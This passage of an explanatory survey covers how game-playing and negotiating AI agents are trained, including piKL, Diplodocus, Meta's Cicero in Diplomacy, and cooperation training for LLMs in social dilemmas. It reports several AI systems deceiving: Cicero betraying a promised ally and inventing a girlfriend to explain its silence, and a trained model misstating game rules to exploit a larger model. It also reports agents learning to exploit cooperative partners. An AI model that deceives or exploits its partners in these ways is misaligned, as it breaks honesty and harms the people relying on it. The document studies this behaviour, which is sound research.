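Imitation has the opposite weakness, because a model that copies human moves predicts people fairly well but tends to play worse than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. The planner looks for actions with a high expected score but subtracts a penalty for moving away from an anchor policy, a model of human behaviour learned by imitation. The penalty has the same form as the one in preference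 training.

For one player choosing among actions $a$, let $Q(a)$ be an action's expected score, $\tau(a)$ the probability that a human would choose it, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the agent chooses it. piKL maximises the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\mu$ for that condition and setting the derivative for each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

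$$Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda - \mu = 0$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the same for every action, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent thus starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value. The working algorithm also has a temperature $\kappa$, which adds randomness early in the calculation and then shrinks:

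$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

With $\kappa$ near zero, this is the previous formula again.

If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.6 and humans choose them 10% and 90% of the time, the human odds in favour of the better action are 1 to 9. piKL multiplies these odds by $e^{0.4/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier is about 1.5, and the agent plays the better action 14% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 55, and the agent plays it 86% of the time. The agent plays the two actions equally often when $\lambda$ is about 0.18.

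Actions that humans rarely choose need a bigger advantage for the agent to play them often. If humans chose the better action only once in a thousand turns, the agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ would play it about 5% of the time. If they never chose it, the agent wouldn't either, however good it was. This keeps the agent away from the private conventions that DORA developed.

In a real game, the value of an order depends on what everyone else does, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it draws an order for each player from the current policies, updates the average value of every alternative against those draws, and recomputes all the policies. This produces a prediction for each opponent and a plan for the agent.

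Jacob and colleagues tested how well their models predicted human moves. In chess, adding search to an imitation model raised its accuracy in predicting moves by players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy on professionals' moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains were small, but search also made the models much stronger, with win rates above 90% against the plain imitation model at some settings. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders as well as imitation did and played substantially better. People plan ahead, so a model of them that includes some planning can be both more accurate and stronger.

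### Why lambda comes from a distribution

Using a single $\lambda$ treats every player as equally careful. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a probability distribution, in a method called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the calculation, the method draws a new $\lambda$ for each player. The higher the $\lambda$, the more that player follows habit rather than calculating.

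A distribution over $\lambda$ lets the planner predict mostly sensible play without ruling out blunders. Suppose people choose a certain bad move 10% of the time, and that move is worth one point less than the alternative. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.18, piKL predicts the blunder in about 0.05% of cases. If half the players have a $\lambda$ of 1 and half have 0.1, the prediction rises to about 2%. Yet in the earlier example, with actions worth 1.0 and 0.6, this mixture and the fixed value both predict the better action half the time.

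The agent can play differently from the way it expects others to play. During games, Diplodocus assumed that all players drew $\lambda$ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chose its own orders using the lowest value. Other players, who didn't know which type they faced, would still expect something like ordinary play from it. All four values were higher on the first turn, so that the openings were varied and looked more like human ones.

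Self-play then trained the value function much as it had for DORA. On each turn, DiL-piKL computes a joint policy $\sigma$ for all seven players, and the value of the current position $s$ moves towards the expected value of the positions that follow:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $r$ is any reward received, $f(s,a)$ is the position after the players' joint orders $a$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. DORA used the same formula, but $\sigma$ now stays near an anchor that the researchers kept fixed throughout training. The value function therefore learns what a position is worth if everyone continues as a competent, recognisably human player. It gives a low value to positions that players could win only by following DORA's conventions.

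### Two hundred games with people

In the Diplodocus study, four agents played in a no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled, and the organisers paid them by the hour to reduce the incentive to collude. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, each trained with two $\lambda$ values. The larger was 0.1 for both, and the smaller was 0.01 for the version named High and 0.0001 for the one named Low. Another agent, BRBot, had trained to maximise its score against six imitators of human play. The ranks below are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition.

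| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor for all players | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor for all players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Opponents imitate people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that human data matters when the partners are human. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is too small to be conclusive. The difference was clearer in a separate test among artificial agents, where both Diplodocus versions scored 28% or 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

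Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They made the second choice even though nothing in the training rewarded being a good partner. Diplodocus played only for its own score, but in a way that human players could follow.

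### Cicero adds conversation

Cicero had to do all this while exchanging an average of 292 messages per game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built it from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). About 40,000 of the games included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in total.

Cicero's planner begins with a model that imitates human orders, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone would make the agent easy to deceive. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who tells the agent how glad they are that it has agreed to leave Paris. In the human games, people mostly wrote such messages after a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even when that was a blunder. Cicero instead uses the imitation model as the anchor for DiL-piKL. A proposal makes the corresponding orders more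 likely, but the planner can still reject them if they lead to a poor position.

In one example, Cicero was playing France and proposed to end a fight with England, and its moves depended on which of three replies England gave. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would retreat and pulled back its own fleet. If England was hostile, Cicero predicted an attack and kept its armies in place. If England accepted on condition that Cicero abandon two centres, Cicero withdrew the fleet but held on to the centres.

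The plan then controls the messages. Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter language model writes each one to fit an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the person it is addressing. To train it, the team needed to know the intent behind every human message. They couldn't use the orders that players later submitted, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. Instead, they trained a separate model to predict the orders each message implied, using conversations in which a lie detector found no deception about orders. In a small test, the predicted orders matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

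Experts judged the effect of adding intents in 126 game situations. For a model that already received the board state as input, intents raised the share of messages consistent with the agent's plan from 83% to 93%, and the share of notably good messages from 29% to 37%.

During play, Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. For the current turn, the intent contains the orders it plans to submit, so a message about this turn's move reflects that plan. For later turns, the intent comes from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflects what a human player might say in the same situation.

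Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. They caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intent. It caught 65% of these mismatches while rejecting 24% of all messages.
- A third predicts how each message would change the other players' orders, and drops messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack to its target.

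### Which parts learned from people

Cicero has no single training signal. Human records taught most of its parts, and the game's score taught the rest.

| Part of Cicero | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Anchor policies | Orders in human games |
| Intent model | Human conversations that passed the lie detector |
| Dialogue model | Internet text, then human Diplomacy messages labelled with intents |
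| Nonsense classifiers | Human messages set against corrupted and machine-written ones |
| Value function and self-play policy | Game score in self-play without messages, with a penalty for leaving a human anchor |

The planner is a calculation, not a trained model, and combines the anchor policies with the value function on every turn. The experts' ratings of messages measured quality and were not used as a reward for the dialogue model.

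Cicero's training never made a message more likely because it had led to a better score. This is the main difference from the negotiators rewarded for a good price, which bluffed more often when bluffing worked. Cicero was also protected from language drift because its self-play involved no language. The score still influenced what Cicero said, because it shaped the plan behind each message and was used to filter out messages that would hurt Cicero's own score.

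Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The players weren't told that one player was an AI, and none of their messages during play showed that they had noticed.

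### How much the talking helped

A high score doesn't show whether Cicero won through its words or its moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by running 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, letting three copies communicate and silencing the other four. The three could use ordinary language, or only messages about specific moves, or messages picked at random from old games.

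The content of the messages made almost no difference. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. But copies of one agent already share the same habits and can predict each other without talking, so conversation may matter more with people, which couldn't be measured in these games.

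The team then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the people knew that machines were playing. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. They won 20. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did with every power, and the gap was widest for Austria, at 7.9 centres to 1.0.

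People were better than Cicero at persuading other players to change their planned moves. Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans in the same way. A persuasion attempt succeeded if a player proposed a move that the recipient hadn't planned and the recipient then made it. People and Cicero each made such attempts in roughly 8% of messages.

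| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. But the software that detected broken commitments was rough. Only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked for promises about particular moves, so it would overlook a player who promised a lasting alliance and then attacked.

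The players had a different impression. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges of this, and correctly spotted just five lies in 2,276 messages between humans. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages (273 lies), than to one another, in about 2% (45 lies).

Players in the human games used to train Cicero generally assumed that the other players were people, and players in Cicero's 40 league games made the same assumption. By the end of Wongkamjan's games, players could identify Cicero fairly reliably, and they treated it differently. The anchor, which models how people treat each other, may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat a known machine. Players' ability to identify Cicero could also explain part of the persuasion gap, since they may have discounted advice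 from a player they took for a bot. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes Cicero's success to its moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he says that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who had also led the 2017 negotiation experiment with books, hats and balls, said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*). Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome all the human lying in its training data (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*).

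Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game records and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England had been fooled. They argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise. In another game, a technical fault left Cicero silent for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

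Cicero's design accounts for much of the disagreement. Cicero is honest in the sense that its messages match the orders it plans for the current turn when it writes them. A promise to help if someone attacks isn't an order for the current turn, so the planned orders don't constrain it. Remarks about a girlfriend have nothing to do with orders, so the language model writes what a person might. The filter that protects Cicero's score also removes true warnings.

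Nor did the design do much to make Cicero keep its word. When it picks its final orders, it maximises

$$u(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected score and $\tau(a)$ is the anchor's probability after the conversation. Suppose that people who have agreed to a move make it 95% of the time and do something else 5% of the time. Keeping the agreement is then worth $0.003 \times \log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 0.009. Cicero would break its promise for any gain in expected score above 0.9 percentage points. Its reasoning about dialogue covered only the current turn, so it didn't weigh how a betrayal might damage trust later in the game.

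Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly classifies Cicero by what it led other players to accept, despite the efforts to make it honest. The North Sea messages count as deception under that definition. But a few chosen transcripts can't show how common such behaviour was, and the rough counts from 2024 suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did. Calling Cicero an "expert liar" overstates the case, but so does saying it would "never intentionally backstab", since the system wasn't built to guarantee that.

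*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* instead changed the game, giving no-press Diplomacy agents a way to negotiate binding contracts over their moves. Because the contracts are binding, no one has to trust an agent to keep them, but most conversations between people and machines have no such enforcement.

### What an anchor preserves

The anchor makes an agent predictable to people by copying what they do, whether or not it is kind. In the earlier example, suppose the action worth 1.0 is a surprise attack on an ally, which 10% of players would make, and the action worth 0.6 is keeping the peace. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent attacks 86% of the time. The calculation doesn't include the ally's loss, so the agent attacks just as often whether the ally would lose a single centre or the whole game. If more people betrayed their allies in that position, the penalty for attacking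 would be even smaller.

An anchored agent is therefore still rewarded only for its own payoff. It shows consideration for others only because the people in its data did, or because cooperating raises its payoff. Diplomacy players accept betrayal as part of the game, so a faithful model of their play includes betrayal.

In driving, the same method has produced more considerate behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained an anchor on 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then ran self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. In the main test, one trained car drove in traffic where every other road user followed a recorded human path.

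The car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios without the anchor and 0.7% with it. A model trained mainly to imitate 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. The anchored cars also left larger gaps, gave way at junctions and cut in less. Of their at-fault collisions, 2% were above the 15 mph threshold for serious injury risk, down from 23%.

Although the anchored car collided less often, it left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for the version without human data, so the share of trips completed safely hardly changed. It also took 64 steps to finish a scenario instead of 38, and this slower driving may account for some of the drop in collisions. The recorded road users couldn't react to the car, so some drove into it from behind, and the tests couldn't show whether a real driver would have understood what it was doing.

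This study's penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, the reverse of piKL's $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. It mainly punishes a policy for neglecting things that people do, while piKL's mainly punishes it for doing things that people don't. *SPACeR* (2025), an earlier driving project, used piKL's direction and took its anchor from a large model trained on the full set of recordings. The 30-minute result suggests that self-play may need far less human data than that, at least to learn how to share a road. More data didn't make the driving look more human, though the anchored cars still scored below the imitation model on realism.

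An anchor also reflects the customs of the place where its data was recorded. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts from a policy learned in one city and adapts it to another through self-play, with a penalty for forgetting the original habits. This works for habits that both cities share. Where they differ, as with the side of the road on which drivers make way for an ambulance, the penalty keeps the policy close to the old custom, and self-play among copies of that policy includes no local drivers whose behaviour could correct it.

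## Training for repeated dilemmas between self-interest and cooperation

The human anchor in Diplodocus and Cicero encouraged cooperation only indirectly. A training signal can encourage it directly if an agent meets the same partner many times and each can respond to what the other did. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this in three social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Models trained on their own payoff became greedy, while training on the players' summed reward made them generous to everyone, including partners who took advantage of them. With a third signal, Advantage Alignment, most models learned to cooperate with partners who cooperated back.

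### Three games of ten rounds

In each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always earns a player more within a round, but two defectors each earn a third of what two cooperators do. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't just repeat training text about it.

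Split No-Comm is a silent version of the game with books, hats and balls. Each round has ten items of each kind, and an item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player. Both players see all the values, and each then states how many items of each kind it wants to keep. If the two claims exceed the supply, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims. With $q$ items and claims of $p_a$ and $p_b$, the first player gets

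$$q_a = q\,\frac{p_a}{\max(q,\;p_a+p_b)}$$

Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both submit their claims to the coins. The program reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can find out whether its partner lied.

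Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, and both say so truthfully. If Alice claims all ten coins and Bob claims none, Alice earns 100 points and Bob earns 0. If Bob also claims ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. Bob's greed has gained him 5 points and cost her 50. In other rounds Bob has the winning hand, and over a long game each player wins about half the time. The split rule then gives these averages per round, where a "yielding" player claims all the coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one:

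| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both yielding | 50 | 50 |
| Yielding and greedy | 25 | 52.5 |
| Both greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The averages have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. A greedy player always earns slightly more than a yielding one against the same partner, but two greedy players earn little more than half of what two yielding players do.

### Training on own payoff

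For the first signal, each agent learned from its own points through self-play with GRPO. The researchers had to adapt GRPO because the prompt in a long game includes everything said so far, and sampling a group of replies at every turn would take too much computation. Instead, they had the agents play several complete games with the same hands or item values, and compared an agent's points from each round onward with its average in the other games.

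Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players, then fell to the greedy level. In Trust-and-Split, that level is 27.5 points per round.

This fits how the agents learn. Claiming more coins earns extra points at once if the partner yields, while claiming fewer only loses points if the partner is greedy. Restraint benefits an agent if its partner later reciprocates, but two copies that don't yet reciprocate give each other no evidence that this will happen.

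The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all ten coins. They had no reason to lie, because a partner that always claims all ten coins ignores what it hears. In the price negotiations, by contrast, stating a false price limit could change the seller's offer.

Cooperation can weaken even without training on game scores. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open-weight models at three stages: after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. Averaged over six games, showing the models the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points in the versions trained on examples, and 11 points in the final versions. Because both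 players were copies of the same version, part of the decline may come from copies reacting to each other's defections.

### What the summed reward leaves exposed

Piche's team used the summed reward as the second signal. The resulting agents earned 49.9 points each when they played each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6.

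A selfish partner could exploit the agents without retaliation because of how they were rewarded. When a greedy partner has the winning hand, yielding produces 100 points in total, while claiming ten coins produces only 55. An agent that maximises the total will therefore keep yielding unless it learns that refusing now would change the partner's behaviour later. The agents had little opportunity to learn this because they trained with copies that had the same goal.

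The cooperators scored less than the 25 points that a yielding player should average against a greedy one, so they must also have given up coins in rounds when they held the winning hand.

Training agents on the sum of their rewards is a natural choice for teammates that already share a goal, but between strangers it works only if all the other agents were trained with the same aim.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

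Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed the third signal for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its behaviour will influence what its partner learns. An early opponent-shaping method, LOLA, simulated the partner's next learning step. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

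Duque's team started from two assumptions. The partner tries to maximise its own total reward, and it chooses better-paying actions more often. If $Q^2(s,b)$ is the total reward the partner can expect after action $b$ in situation $s$, the probability that it takes this action is

$$\pi^2(b\mid s)\;\propto\; e^{\beta Q^2(s,b)}$$

If the agent responds generously to an action, that action becomes more valuable to the partner, who will take it more often. The agent should therefore be generous after actions that helped it and ungenerous after actions that hurt it.

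To turn this into a training signal, the method looks at each earlier round $k$ and asks how well it went for the agent. The answer is the agent's advantage, $A^1_k$, which is positive if the agent did better than usual. The method then multiplies the sum of these past advantages by the partner's advantage in the current round, $A^2_t$, which is positive if the agent's present action works out well for the partner. The credit for the action is

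$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The first term is the ordinary own-payoff signal. In the second, $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight, while $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole term. With $\beta$ at zero, only the own-payoff signal remains. Otherwise the sign of the added term depends on how the agent has fared so far:

| Agent's past rounds | Effect of the action on the partner | The added term makes the action |
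|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | Good | More likely |
| Better than usual | Bad | Less likely |
| Worse than usual | Good | Less likely |
| Worse than usual | Bad | More likely |

Piche's team used $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent's advantage in the only previous round was +2, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for the partner. The added term is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 4 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 3.24$, so the total credit is +2.24 and training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's advantage in the previous round had been −2 instead, the total credit would be −4.24 and training would discourage cooperation.

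Small networks that Duque and colleagues trained in this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But the researchers also proved that the added term has no effect once both players are at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the method has to steer the agents away from defection before they reach it.

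If $\beta$ is too small, the agents become greedy as before, and if it is too large, the added term overwhelms the agent's own reward. Piche and colleagues found that agents could raise the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greed in each game, which was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

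### Results against cooperators and greedy agents

The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this signal, repeating the training eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The averages for Trust-and-Split were:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
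|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment agents scored only 1.3 points less than they would have by being greedy themselves. In one transcript, an agent claimed the coins after its partner had been greedy with a losing hand. It went back to cooperating two rounds later, after its partner had started cooperating again.

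Two of the eight training runs for this game produced greedy agents. If these two runs averaged 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46, which is much closer to the maximum than the overall average of 41.6.

The agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Much of this gap may come from the same two runs. If those two did as well against cooperators as the greedy agents had, the other six earned about as much as their partners. In Split No-Comm the gap was larger, at 134 to 103, and a similar calculation still leaves the successful runs well ahead. The formula allows this because it includes the agent's own payoff, which the agent can raise at the expense of a partner that never retaliates.

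The figures also show that when everyone uses either greedy or Advantage Alignment agents, a self-interested client would choose an Advantage Alignment agent once about 10% of partners are of the same type. It then earns more on average, because the gain from cooperating is large and the loss to greedy partners is small. When everyone uses either greedy or summed-reward agents, the client does better with a greedy agent, however many partners cooperate.

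### An opponent trained to exploit

A stricter test of an agent is to freeze it and train an opponent to earn as much as possible from it. Piche and colleagues first tested the 7-billion-parameter learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, which played Trust-and-Split at its low reasoning setting and had no training in the game.

After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outperform the larger one, having learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should claim fewer. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted this. In one transcript, its reasoning worked through the arithmetic without checking whether the claim was true. A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, ended similarly after about 150 steps.

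When the team froze the Advantage Alignment agents instead, new opponents couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that reciprocity can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but a different learning method or a longer search might find a weakness that these opponents missed. The comparison also favours agents that had practised the game over a model that hadn't.

### Which parts mattered, and where the method failed

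An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

The team then removed parts of the training one at a time, with three runs for each version. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run of every game. The choice of training partners mattered most in Split No-Comm. The full method draws the partner from a store of earlier versions half the time, so that an agent doesn't adapt only to its latest copy. Without this store, the average fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy players earn. In Trust-and-Split, the average fell from 41 to 27 without the comparison between games with the same hands, because luck in the hands obscured the effect of the agent's choices.

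In the weaker runs, training often failed because the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during play no longer matched those the learning algorithm used. The updates became poor, and the model's language drifted until it had trouble following the required answer format.

The method also didn't transfer directly to Olmo3 7B Instruct, where all three runs broke down and produced malformed output after roughly 400 steps. These runs reused the settings from Qwen, so different settings might help, but the positive results so far come from a single model family.

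All three games have only two players. In a larger group, one agent's defection can hurt several others, and refusing to cooperate in response punishes innocent agents along with the defector. The formula includes only one partner's advantage and has no obvious way to direct the punishment at the defector alone.

### Who knows the partner's reward?

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's payoffs during training to calculate $A^2_t$. A finished agent plays without them.

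In self-play, the developer knows both agents' payoffs because it runs both copies and the simulation scores them. A company that trains agents for two of its own departments might also know what each department wants. But a firm that negotiates with a supplier usually can't see the supplier's profit, and the supplier has good reason to hide it.

The developer can still train the agent in a simulation and then use it with real partners, but the invented payoffs have to resemble the real ones. If the simulated supplier cares only about price and the real one cares more about delivery dates, the agent may mistake a harmful move for a favour and reciprocate incorrectly.

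*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train an agent without access to its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its moves. It then estimates the partner's payoff by using its own value function to evaluate the result as if it were in the partner's place. Adding this estimate to its own value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent switches between the two policies depending on how the partner behaves.

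In small two-player games, one such agent could teach ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate. But the agent has to put itself in its partner's place, so the two must be in similar positions. Their payoffs can differ in size as long as both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same pattern. Two fishing companies deciding how much to catch from one lake meet these conditions, but the buyer and seller of a van don't.

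### Rewards drawn from moral principles

A developer can also write a moral rule into the reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used such rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, in a prisoner's dilemma that paid 4 points for defecting against a cooperator. One reward was utilitarian, the sum of both players' points. Another was based on deontological ethics, which judges whether an action follows a norm. It deducted 3 points when the agent defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and was zero otherwise.

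The norm-based reward requires knowing the partner's last move but not the partner's payoff. Combined with the agent's own points, it makes tit-for-tat the best choice within each round. After the partner has cooperated, cooperating is better whatever the partner does next. It earns 3 rather than $4 - 3 = 1$ if the partner cooperates again, and 0 rather than −2 if the partner defects. After the partner has defected, the penalty no longer applies, so defecting earns more.

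Agents trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall and learned to avoid defecting against cooperators. Agents trained on the norm alone almost never broke it, and they also tended to cooperate where the norm allowed either action. The model trained only on game points learned to defect even against a tit-for-tat partner, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points per round and steady defection only 1 after the first round. It seems to have learned from the immediate payoffs of its actions and not from their later consequences.

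Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents in four other games with similar payoff tables. The norm carried over well. The utilitarian agents cooperated in nearly every situation, even in a game where the total payoff is higher if players defect. They had learned to pick the cooperative action rather than maximise the total.

Both rewards rely on someone to label each action as cooperation or defection. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma already define which move is which, but in a negotiation someone would have to judge whether a hard opening offer or an unanswered question counts as defection.

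Extending such rewards to larger groups has proved difficult. Yves, a researcher in Zurich, applied for a grant in 2026 to train models on several two-player dilemmas and then test them on sharing a resource among many players. The proposal reports that cooperation learned in single-turn, two-player games hadn't yet transferred. It suggests training over several turns and working out which step deserves credit.

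*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports more success with repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Training on moral rewards in numerical games of this kind reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings, but training on games of reciprocity between pairs did not. The games also had to suit the model's ability. Pairwise games may therefore be poorly suited to teaching a general habit of considering others, even though they are the easiest way to teach reciprocity.

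### Contracts and mediators instead of retraining

All these methods depend on developers choosing to use them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that this is a weakness if selfish agents earn more. They changed the rules of the game instead of the models. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

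A contract moves points between players. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does.

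A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. It could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and neither player can gain by choosing not to delegate. In the experiments, the models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

The researchers also tested repeated play with the same partner, and reputation systems in which partners change but their past actions are visible. They scaled the results so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. To simulate users switching to more successful models, they then repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more than average.

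| Rule added to the game | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

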